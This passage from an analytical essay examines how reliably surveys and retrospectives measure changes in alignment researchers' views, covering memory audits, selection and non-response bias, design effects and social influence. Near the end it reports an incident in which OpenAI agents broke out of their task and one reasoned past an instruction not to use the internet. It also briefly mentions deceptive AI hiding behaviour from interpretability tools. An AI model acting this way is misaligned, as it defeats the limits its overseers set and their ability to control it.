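1. Choose the retrospectives by a fixed rule, such as every post on LessWrong in a given period whose title announces a change of view. From each, copy one claim about an earlier opinion, with its date, and the author's present opinion on the same point.
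2. Have someone who has not read the retrospective search for the author's dated statements on that point, within perhaps six months of the date. This person keeps everything relevant, including statements that conflict, and notes when there is nothing to find.
3. Remove names, dates and references to particular models. Two coders then place the recalled opinion, the recorded opinion and the present opinion on the same scale, for example from 1 (capability will rise gradually) to 7 (it will jump suddenly). They work separately and do not know which passage is which.
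4. Compare the change that the author reported with the change that the record shows. Count the cases in which memory enlarged the change, those in which it hid some or all of it, and those in which it reversed the direction.

Memory errors that enlarge a change of view need to be counted separately from those that hide one because, like conversions in opposite directions, they can cancel in an average. Suppose that in 20 disagreements between memory and the record, 15 enlarged the change and five hid it. If both errors were equally common, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

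Old statements vary too, as Converse's respondents and Christiano's warning about his own numbers show. If an author made two statements within a few weeks, the difference between them suggests how much variation to ignore. The auditor should compare probabilities only if they refer to the same outcome, conditions and time limit. The auditor should also report how many claims had no matching dated statement, because researchers who leave good records may remember better than those who don't.

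No independent audit of this kind is known for alignment researchers. The closest is Christiano's 2023 review of his own earlier posts, in which he chose and judged the passages himself.

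## Who answers, who writes and who has left

Even a careful audit of researchers' memories would cover only people who had published something to check their memories against. A researcher's opinion enters the record only if the researcher is invited to a survey or has somewhere to publish, replies or writes, and counts as part of the field at the time. If meeting any of these conditions depends on the opinion itself, the record can show a change when nobody changed their mind, or miss one when many people did.

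### Who gets an invitation

In mid-2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put a set of disputed statements to a panel of 14 people and to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes across 15 statements. Both groups used a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) described the panel to voters as "14 alignment researchers".

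Howie Lempel, a reader, thought this description was misleading. Lempel counted about five panellists who mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, one who worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who had recently written more about AI's effects on nonhumans than about any other AI topic. That is half the panel, and Lempel doubted that anyone would estimate such a high share among core alignment researchers. CaML replied that the criticism was fair, but that it helped to have people who had thought deeply about these subjects.

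The two groups disagreed on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. The choice of panellists could explain the whole difference. If the seven people Lempel had in mind averaged +3.6 and the other seven averaged −1.2, like the forum, the panel would average +1.2. If people like the first seven made up only a tenth of the field and the rest averaged −1.2, the field would average about −0.7.

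The groups also differed on a question about alignment difficulty. On the forum, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Neither group's answers are a neutral standard for judging the other's. People could vote only on the Effective Altruism Forum, although CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten.

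The February 2026 summit survey led to a similar dispute, because its organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. One critic wrote that the invitations favoured people who shared one circle's outlook. The critic associated this circle with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that the circle represented about 30% of the thinking on these subjects. Attendees had also received memos from prominent members of the circle that argued for more work on takeover by humans using AI, and the survey then found strong support for such work.

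An organiser replied that some selection was fair at an event about existential risk, and that the memos had probably mattered less than the critic supposed. The memo platform soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes, and some that the organisers had highlighted ranked low. The organiser also thought, without full data, that many people had answered the survey before reading much.

This reply partly answers the complaint about the memos, but not the one about the guest list. Another commenter pointed out that at least five other circles care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

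A survey's average can change because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. The 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave a mean risk estimate of about 38%. Five of them worked at MIRI, and they were far more pessimistic than the rest. If ten of the 27 had worked at MIRI and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been 47%.

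Recruiting through personal contacts has similar effects. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, drew its sample from attendees of one conference and the research team's own networks. The sample included too few industry researchers relative to their influence on the field. The same gap would be serious in a survey of alignment researchers, many of whom now work at AI companies.

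### The sixty who did not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Pollsters can easily calculate its largest possible size if they have a fixed list of invitees, as Clarke and colleagues had in 2020. Of their 135 invitees, 60 did not reply. If all 75 respondents answered the question about the "Superintelligence" scenario, the 69% who had lowered their estimate were about 52 people. The share among all 135 depends on how the other 60 would have answered.

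| Non-respondents who would have reported lowering their estimate | Share of all 135 invitees |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 15 of 60 | 50% |
| 30 of 60 | 61% |
| All 60 | 83% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by 44 percentage points, the share of invitees who did not reply. In general, if r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, the share of all invitees who would give it lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). These limits hold however the people who did not reply would have answered. They would be wider if some respondents had skipped the question. If only 60 of the 75 had answered it, the 69% would be about 41 people and the range would run from 30% to 86%.

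The usual margin of error gives a much more comfortable impression. For a random sample of 75 from a population of 135, the standard error of a 69% share is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 75) × √(60 / 134) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The first square root is the ordinary formula. The second corrects for the small population, since a sample that includes more than half of it has less sampling error. Doubling the result gives a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 76%.

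That interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 75 respondents were the invitees who chose to reply, and their views may have influenced that choice. Someone who still firmly expected a sudden takeover might have seen little point in dividing probability among rival scenarios, and someone who had lost interest in all such scenarios might have ignored the email.

The true figure is unlikely to be close to 39% or 83%, since either would require all 60 non-respondents to be alike. It is also fairly safe to say that most of the 135 invitees would have reported lowering their estimate. A majority is 68 people, which would be reached if at least 16 of the 60 non-respondents (27%) would have reported a fall, less than half the rate among respondents. But the calculation assumes that respondents' memories are accurate, and it doesn't cover researchers whom Clarke and colleagues never invited.

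Some people decline to answer for reasons not obviously related to optimism or pessimism. Vasco Grilo told Brazilek and colleagues that he would like to take part in their polls in principle, but that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how they defined their terms. Losing people like him may not make a field look calmer or more worried, but it means more of the answers come from people who are comfortable with vague questions.

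Repeating a survey removes this error from the trend only if the same kinds of people decline each time, and people's reasons for declining can change. Suppose a field has 100 people, half of them worried about AI, and nobody's opinion changes. In the first survey, 60% of each half replies, so half of the respondents are worried. By the second, the relaxed half has lost interest and only 30% of it replies, while the worried half still replies at 60%. The respondents are now 30 worried people and 15 relaxed ones, so concern seems to have risen from 50% to 67%.

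### How the Expert Survey checked for bias

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Among respondents, 38% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 91%, even though the large sample gives the 38% figure a standard error of less than one percentage point.

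Astral Codex Ten had raised the concern that the least speculative-minded people in an earlier wave might have thought the whole issue stupid and not returned the form. A reader made a similar objection to the 2023 results in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), and noted that some medical journals want response rates above 60%. Even a 60% response rate would leave a possible range of 40 percentage points, so the important question is why people declined.

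The survey's organisers tried to prevent people from declining because of their opinions. AI Impacts says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could still guess more from the names, affiliations and links in the email. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos, including MIRI's and none at all, and saw no systematic difference in response, but this was not a careful experiment.

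The organisers also paid people, to give those with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also sent AI authors a neutrally worded invitation, and 6.2% of recipients took part.

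Another check compared public information about people who replied and people who did not. In 2023, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the same pattern in a separate 2019 survey, where less-cited researchers and academics were more likely to answer. Citation counts had no significant relationship with forecasts of when machines would match people at every task, so a shortage of highly cited researchers did not necessarily distort those forecasts. But this check can't show whether respondents and non-respondents with similar careers held different opinions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, says that it could not rule out bias from traits the researchers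 had not measured.

People who start a survey and give up can also bias the results. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished. AI Impacts considered the worst case, in which the 5% who gave up and another 5% who skipped a question about extinction were the least concerned people in the sample. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance.

To test whether worried people were more likely to respond, AI Impacts relies most on a comparison with respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of AI, so an excess of worried volunteers cannot have produced the headline figure. The check is less sensitive than it looks, because so many answers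 cluster at 5%. It also can't measure how many people declined because they found the subject foolish.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to answer for a related reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear AI doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will be able to do every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and later regretted it.

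Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard would be more likely to reply, and the citation figures support her about junior people. She also objected to the choice of whom to invite, because the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, because it is important to know. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't address Mitchell's point about who replies.

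At most 492 people did what Dietterich did, since that is how many opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the worst outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share who gave it at least a 10% chance from 38% to about 32%. The share who gave it at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, bringing the median just below 5%. The assumption is extreme, since people also leave surveys because they are busy, and extinction did not come up until the third page. Refusals after opening the survey therefore can't explain away researchers' concern, though they could shift the much-quoted median slightly. The remaining 15,000 or so people never opened the survey, and the main safeguard against their views having influenced that choice is that the email told them little about it.

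### Checks for a survey of alignment researchers

An invitation that doesn't name the survey's subject would work poorly for alignment researchers, who would probably recognise the pollster and guess it. The pollster could still avoid mentioning changes of mind, so that people who had changed their views would be no keener than others to reply. The pollster could not compare the results with those of people who had barely considered the issue, because no alignment researcher fits that description.

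Other survey organizers could easily copy the payment, since $50 for each of 135 people comes to $6,750. Paying people on a fixed list would also be safer than paying those who answer an open call like AE Studio's. Organizers could also report how many people dropped out, and at which question, at no cost.

Many alignment researchers have published their opinions, so an investigator could read posts written before a survey began and check whether people who replied were as worried as people who didn't. The Expert Survey had to compare its respondents and non-respondents on traits such as employer and citations, which are at best indirect evidence of opinion.

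If the groups differ, the pollster can give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom reply. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does this by estimating each person's chance of responding from their field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier AI use, which were known for everyone contacted. In an alignment survey, if 40 of 60 academics replied but only 5 of 15 company researchers did, each academic who replied would count as 1.5 people and each company researcher as three. The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who reply hold the same views as those who don't. If the five company researchers replied because they disagreed with their colleagues, the weighting would make the result less accurate.

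Researchers can avoid this assumption by pursuing a few randomly chosen non-respondents. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in their 2012–13 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't answered and pressed them to reply. Three did, and their forecasts didn't suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to be sure.

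Following up with non-respondents could work better in a small field, because the pollster may know many of them personally. Suppose Clarke and colleagues had picked 15 of their 60 non-respondents at random and persuaded all of them to answer, and eight said they had lowered their estimate. That would imply that about 32 of the 60 had lowered it, and so 84 of the 135, or 62%. The margin of error would be about 10 points, narrowing the range from 39–83% to 52–72%. If any of the 15 still refused, each would stand for four non-respondents and add about three points to the uncertainty.

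### Retrospectives that nobody writes

A survey sent to a fixed list of people at least shows how many did not reply, but nobody knows how many researchers considered writing about their views and decided against it. Those whose views have changed have more reason to write, because they have news, a story and perhaps advice for others. A post saying only that its author's views had not changed since 2019 would give people little reason to read it.

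Researchers who haven't changed their minds also publish, usually to argue for their position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, Hubinger explained why he was still worried. He adapted it from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. Staff at other companies may have written similar documents that never became public, and publication may depend on the employer as well as the author.

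Published retrospectives can give a misleading picture of the field. Suppose that, out of 200 researchers, 20 have become much less worried, 20 have become much more worried, and 160 have hardly changed their views. Five of the first group, two of the second and one of the third publish retrospectives. Seven of the eight posts would then describe a change of view, and five would describe growing optimism, even though 80% of the researchers hardly changed and the rest split evenly. These publication rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers who have become less worried might write more often because their news is more surprising, or less often because they see less need to warn anyone.

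Readers also can't always tell from the public record how large a real change was. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether alignment or slowing AI down deserves more money and effort. They exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other, and published only the final pair. They report that they convinced each other on many points and that their positions converged a lot. The first drafts would have been ideal dated statements, but readers can't see them and have to rely on the writers' own account of how far they moved.

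Someone could collect a better sample of personal accounts by starting from a list of people and asking each for a few sentences, including those with nothing new to say. John Wentworth's yearly research updates have a similar advantage, because their timing does not depend on whether he has changed his mind.

### People who leave

A researcher who decides that alignment is nearly solved has less reason to keep working on it. Garriga-Alonso left his job for this sort of reason, so a later survey of only people employed in the field would miss him.

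Such departures can hide changes of view from surveys. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are worried about AI. Because of language models, 20 of the 60 decide that the danger is small, and all 20 leave the field. Concern among the original 100 has fallen by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. But a survey of the 80 who remain would find 40 worried, or 50%, a fall of only 10 points. If the survey also asked whether they had changed their minds, all 80 could truthfully say no.

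People also leave because they have become more worried. Someone who loses hope in alignment research may decide to campaign for slower AI development instead, a move discussed in Herd and cousin_it's debate. If ten of the 60 worried researchers did that and nobody else moved, 50 of the remaining 90 would be worried. Measured concern would fall from 60% to 56% because ten researchers had become more alarmed. Others may leave from exhaustion or despair. There is no count of departures by motive, so departures could raise or lower measured concern overall.

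*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career choices could also lower risk estimates among researchers in the wider AI field, presumably because people who think a technology is very dangerous are less likely to build it. Alignment instead attracts people who think the risk is serious, since few people devote a career to a danger they consider remote.

When people move between the two groups, each group's average can change even if no one has revised an estimate. Suppose AI researchers in general put the risk at 10% on average, and alignment researchers put it at 35%. If a machine-learning researcher who puts it at 20% takes a job in alignment, both averages fall, because her estimate is above the average in the field she left and below the average in the field she joined.

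The 135 people invited in 2020 would be a good starting point for a panel that follows members when they change jobs, because the list predates ChatGPT and includes people who didn't reply. Some will have moved to AI companies, government or campaigning, and others will have left the field. A poll based on today's staff lists would miss many of them, including some whose views had changed the most.

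## A small field whose members influence one another

A panel that followed the 135 invitees from 2020 would show which of them had changed their minds, but not whether they had done so independently. That matters more when people use the survey not just to describe what the group thinks but as evidence about the subject itself, for instance when they argue that alignment must be easier than it looked because so many researchers now think so.

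Suppose ten researchers conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. It is true that all ten now think so however they got there, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether they reached the conclusion independently. Say that a researcher who studies the question alone is twice as likely to reach this conclusion if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent conclusions then multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an outsider who started at 10% should end up above 99%. If one researcher studied the question and the other nine took that colleague's word for it, the odds only double, and the outsider should end up at 18%.

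When people in the field were asked about the AI safety movement's mistakes in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, insularity and a lack of independent thought were among the most common answers.

### The same people in two surveys

Bensinger's 2021 survey went to four organisations that Schuett and his co-authors had also invited in 2020: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. Of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, 21 named one of these four. The two surveys received 119 replies in total. These could have come from 119 people, or from only 81 if everyone who replied in 2021, except the six who named OpenAI, had also replied in 2020.

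Outsiders can't narrow this range, because Bensinger removed the names before publishing the answers and the individual answers from 2020 are not public. So where the two surveys agree, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Overlap between the two surveys' respondents would help anyone who could link their answers. It would also help explain why the median risk estimate in Bensinger's survey was three times the one from 2020. If many people answered both surveys, less of that gap can come from differences of opinion, and more must come from the questions and format. Bensinger thought the two populations differed a good deal, because the 2020 survey reached more small groups and fewer AI researchers.

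The people who study opinion in this field also belong to it. According to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman commented on the wording of the questions. Shulman proposed adding something like the second question, and Shah suggested including Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy in the survey. Their advice probably improved the survey, but any blind spot that people in the field share could have affected the questions as well as the answers.

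### How many separate opinions there are

Household surveys have a similar difficulty. Neighbours tend to be alike, so ten households in one village usually reveal less about a country than one household in each of ten villages. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, explain the standard measure of this loss of precision, which Leslie Kish named the design effect in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling method used, divided by the variance it would have if the same number of people had been picked individually at random. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

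For groups of equal size, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a formula that PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains for surveys carried out at several sites. So

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of respondents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If colleagues are no more alike than strangers, ρ is 0 and nothing is lost. If colleagues always give the same answer, ρ is 1 and each organisation counts as one person.

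Suppose the 75 respondents of 2020 had come in equal numbers from the 12 named organisations, with a correlation of 0.2 within each. Then m is 6.25, the design effect is 2.05, and the 75 people provide as much information as about 37 independent respondents. Both the correlation and the equal groups are assumptions, since some respondents worked independently and nobody has published how many came from each organisation. Uneven groups would lower the effective sample size further. If one organisation had supplied 20 people and the other 11 had supplied five each, the 75 would be equivalent to about 29 independent respondents.

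Bensinger's published answers allow a rough estimate of ρ for a similar population. Among the 27 people who named an employer, the correlation between colleagues' answers to the second question was about 0.6. Without the five respondents from MIRI, the estimate falls to zero: at the other four organisations, people's answers were no more similar to their colleagues' than to anyone else's. In 2020 only one of the 43 respondents who named an affiliation worked at MIRI, so a value well below 0.6 is more plausible for that survey.

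This loss is tolerable for describing opinion. With 37 people instead of 75, the standard error of the 69% who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" rises from 5.3 percentage points to 7.6. This correction is needed only when generalising from the 12 organisations to others that nobody surveyed, and can be ignored when describing only the 135 invitees.

When people use agreement as evidence, ρ has to measure how far researchers tend to make the same mistakes, which can extend across organisations. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed estimates with correlated errors and found that a set of such sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of respondents in the field has the same correlation, the whole field is a single group, so m equals n in the formula. The table shows how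 many independent opinions 75 opinions are worth in each case.

| Correlation | Only between colleagues in the same organisation | Between all 75 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, adding people soon makes little difference. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. With a correlation of 0.2, the first ten researchers are worth 3.6 independent opinions, the next 65 add only about one more, and the total can never exceed five, however many researchers are added.

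Readers can't tell from a survey which column is closer to the truth. An error that all respondents share shifts the average but not the differences between their answers, so the answers alone don't reveal it.

Researchers could reduce the correlation by not talking to one another, but they would also know less. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), a review of mathematical arguments for trusting majorities, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann describe this as a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. In the earlier *Independent opinions?* (2013), they distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on factors such as what evidence people have in common. For example, two alignment researchers who have never met may both have spent a year using GPT-4. If its good behaviour is a poor guide to stronger systems, it will have misled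 both without either influencing the other.

### What readers told Jenner and Chan

Either shared evidence or social influence could explain the changes of view in the retrospectives, and readers suggested social influence to two of the writers. In a comment on *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, one reader told Erik Jenner that nearly all his changes were what one would predict from someone trying to fit in better with "a nice social group" that works on AI risk.

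Jenner agreed that he had moved towards the views of particular people, including academics, Christiano and Redwood Research. He admitted that this alone could not show whether their arguments had convinced him or whether he had absorbed their views through exposure and a wish to belong. He thought he had good reasons for the changes, including specific arguments, new data and what had worked in his own research, but that exposure had probably played some part. He would try to correct for this influence if he needed a careful estimate, though he saw no principled way to do so.

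Jenner then admitted that some of his earlier views had also come from the people around him. He had never thought hard about the idea that AI would bring either utopia or everyone's death, because it seemed to be accepted wisdom, and he was very surprised when he first read Christiano arguing against part of it. This admission weakens the case that he gave up a considered position because of evidence, but it supports his defence that he had now heard both sides and before had heard only one.

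The reader replied that the point was not copying, but that Jenner's changes all led towards a world in which small contributions are worth making, so it feels natural to work cheerfully with other people. Someone who believes that only a brilliant theory can prevent disaster has less reason to enjoy an ordinary day's experiments. The reader called this only one hypothesis and accepted that there could be correct reasons for the same changes.

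Jenner answered that he worked mainly because research was fun, and that his new views did not make it more enjoyable than it had been at the start of his PhD. He recalled that his private notes from that time were already upbeat. Such notes are good evidence against the reader's second explanation, since someone who was already cheerful had little need to change his views to feel better. They don't rule out the first explanation, because cheerful people also absorb their friends' opinions.

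A reader of Lawrence Chan's *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* commented that Chan's changes of view were so close to those of the average person in the Bay Area working to reduce existential risk that they could almost summarize them. The reader did not mean this as a criticism, and noted that Chan and the others could all be right. Chan replied that the remark seemed correct, "at least directionally".

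If the reader was right, Chan's retrospective describes well how his community changed, but it adds only weak evidence about AI for anyone who already knew what the community thought.

### Telling shared evidence from imitation

The timing of changes can help show whether researchers are responding to evidence or imitating one another. If they respond to a new model, their views should change soon after it appears, wherever they work and whoever their friends are. If they imitate, the change should start with a few well-known people and reach others later through friends and colleagues. One detail in Chan's account favours evidence over imitation. He had come across the idea that larger models would keep improving, partly through people at OpenAI, well before GPT-2 persuaded him of it, so contact with people who held the view had not been enough.

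Timing is less useful when an argument caused the change. Most of the shift in views that respondents reported in 2020 happened before GPT-3, when much of the new material was a few writers' criticism of the older case. Good arguments and fashions both spread from person to person, so the dates when people changed their views look similar in either case. Even if every reader judged the argument on its merits, they would all be checking the same argument, which is stronger evidence than a single opinion but much weaker than the same number of separate discoveries.

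A second test compares communities that have little contact but have seen the same models. The best available comparison is with the AI researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. After 2022 they expected powerful AI sooner than they had before, as did Jenner and Chan, which suggests that everyone was responding to the same progress. But they rated the alignment problem as harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while Chan became more hopeful about simple methods.

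A former sceptic described the same change about dates in the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*. This person had considered AI unimportant and a forecast of AGI by 2047 absurdly optimistic, but now thought the AI safety community had been right about the pace of progress. People can agree about the pace without agreeing about the danger. In the University College London survey that Karanam describes, only 3% of AI researchers named an out-of-control AI that threatens humanity as their greatest worry. The figure doesn't measure a change of view, but it suggests that familiarity with AI systems is not enough to give people the concerns of alignment researchers. They may also need to be familiar with the arguments, which mostly come from the same small circle.

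Predictions are the most convincing test. In the thread under his post, Jenner gave a 25% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would turn most requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into correct changes, including jobs that take a human developer a few days. He gave 50% by the end of 2028. If he later revises his dates, anyone can compare the revision with his original forecast. But the forecast doesn't include what he would conclude about alignment. To test that, a researcher would have to write something like "If models can do this by 2026, and nobody has caught one scheming, I will halve my estimate." A researcher who then halved it would be following a rule chosen before knowing what colleagues would think.

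Surveys could also measure deference directly. One reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking people for both the estimate they reach by their own reasoning and the one they hold after considering other people's opinions. The reader expected the second estimates to vary less from person to person. Someone using the survey as evidence about AI should count only the first estimates, although these also draw on arguments researchers have heard from one another.

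### Predictable changes of mind

Chan's reader described a movement that had gone on for five to ten years. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) examines what a reasonable person's estimates can do over such a period. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then working at Open Philanthropy, starts from the fact that a coherent estimate already includes what one expects to learn. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today should be

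0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Someone who says 10% today, but can tell that they would say 50% on meeting the model, has left out something they already know.

The average change a person expects in their confidence, with each possible change weighted by its probability, must be zero. Carlsmith points out that the direction of the next change can still be predictable, though people often assume it can't be. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. The likely small rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall to zero.

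This limits the chance that a coherent person can give to a large change in their own estimate. They can give at most a 50% chance to their estimate doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it growing tenfold. If someone at 10% thought there was a 60% chance of reaching 20%, their average future estimate would be at least 12%, so their current estimate should not be 10%. The same rule applies to falls, using the probability that there will be no catastrophe. A researcher who goes from 50% to 10% has raised that probability from 50% to 90%, or 1.8 times, so they could coherently have given such a fall a chance of up to 1/1.8, or about 56%. If all researchers started at 50% and read the same evidence in the same way, the whole field could make that fall together without anyone copying anyone else.

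A long series of small falls is possible too. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard. They expect a one-in-five chance of an unmistakable warning each year if it is, and no such warning if it is not. Each year without a warning then lowers their estimate a little, to 16.7%, 13.8%, 11.3%, 9.3% and, after five years, 7.6%. At the start, the researcher should have been 87% sure that five years would pass without a warning. Colleagues with the same expectations would lower their estimates in step.

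A long shared drift can therefore occur without imitation or bad reasoning. It is consistent with a response to evidence if the researchers could have said in advance what unlikely bad news would have sharply raised their estimates. Social influence seems more likely if each step moved them closer to opinions they already knew their colleagues held. Someone who trusts those colleagues enough to expect to agree with them in two years has reason to agree with them now.

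Jenner made roughly this kind of prediction. He thought that if he talked a lot to people who were certain that unaligned AI would kill everyone, he might move back towards their view a bit. Some of their arguments would be new to him, and those could give him good reason to change his mind. But if he can predict which way these people would move him, part of the change must come from their company rather than from anything he learns.

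In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist, and he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He concluded that he may simply have been wrong before, and didn't try to find evidence strong enough to justify the change.

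He thinks the error came partly from accepting an argument without feeling that it was real. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from 2026, gives another example. Its author, who works for an AI safety organisation, found Yudkowsky's case for doom intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about it. As the author read more and became more involved in the community, milder views began to seem more sensible. Then the public learned that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their task, and that one had reasoned its way past an explicit instruction not to use the internet. The author now thinks a serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds, and admits that much of this was already obvious to many people in the field.

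The author became calmer while joining a community and more alarmed after an event, so one person's history may contain both kinds of influence. The event was new evidence, but the author says its vividness removed a "protective emotional buffer". Thousands of people who read the same vivid story might change their minds in the same week. Those changes would pass the timing test, yet people would seem to have learned more than they had.

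### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Influence can also change what people are willing to say. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. These are fair questions about his career, but they don't address whether he is right. The author feared that such responses make it harder for people in the field to change their minds.

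Violet Hour, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why good news may be unwelcome. Someone who has built a career and a reputation on a pessimistic forecast might sincerely be relieved if it proved wrong, but would find it painful to learn that it had been unreasonable from the start, because their projects would seem less worthwhile and their community less wise. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than others, and notes that people also have plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions.

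Pressure can discourage alarming opinions too. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, because it might make the community look weird, but gave the honest figure anyway. Bensinger suggested that a person who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. If the first few people to publish estimates happen to be optimists, other optimists may feel freer to speak and pessimists less free. Another reader objected to this explanation because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, although anonymity should have made pessimists more willing to answer honestly.

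These pressures can make it look as if researchers have changed their minds when they have only become more willing to say what they think. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers privately expect alignment to go well, but only 10 are willing to say so. Then a respected colleague publishes an optimistic essay, and the other 20 feel free to speak. The number of optimists seems to have tripled within a few weeks, and the essay seems to have persuaded 20 people, though none of them has changed their view. Private notes or an anonymous survey from before the essay would show that they were already optimistic.
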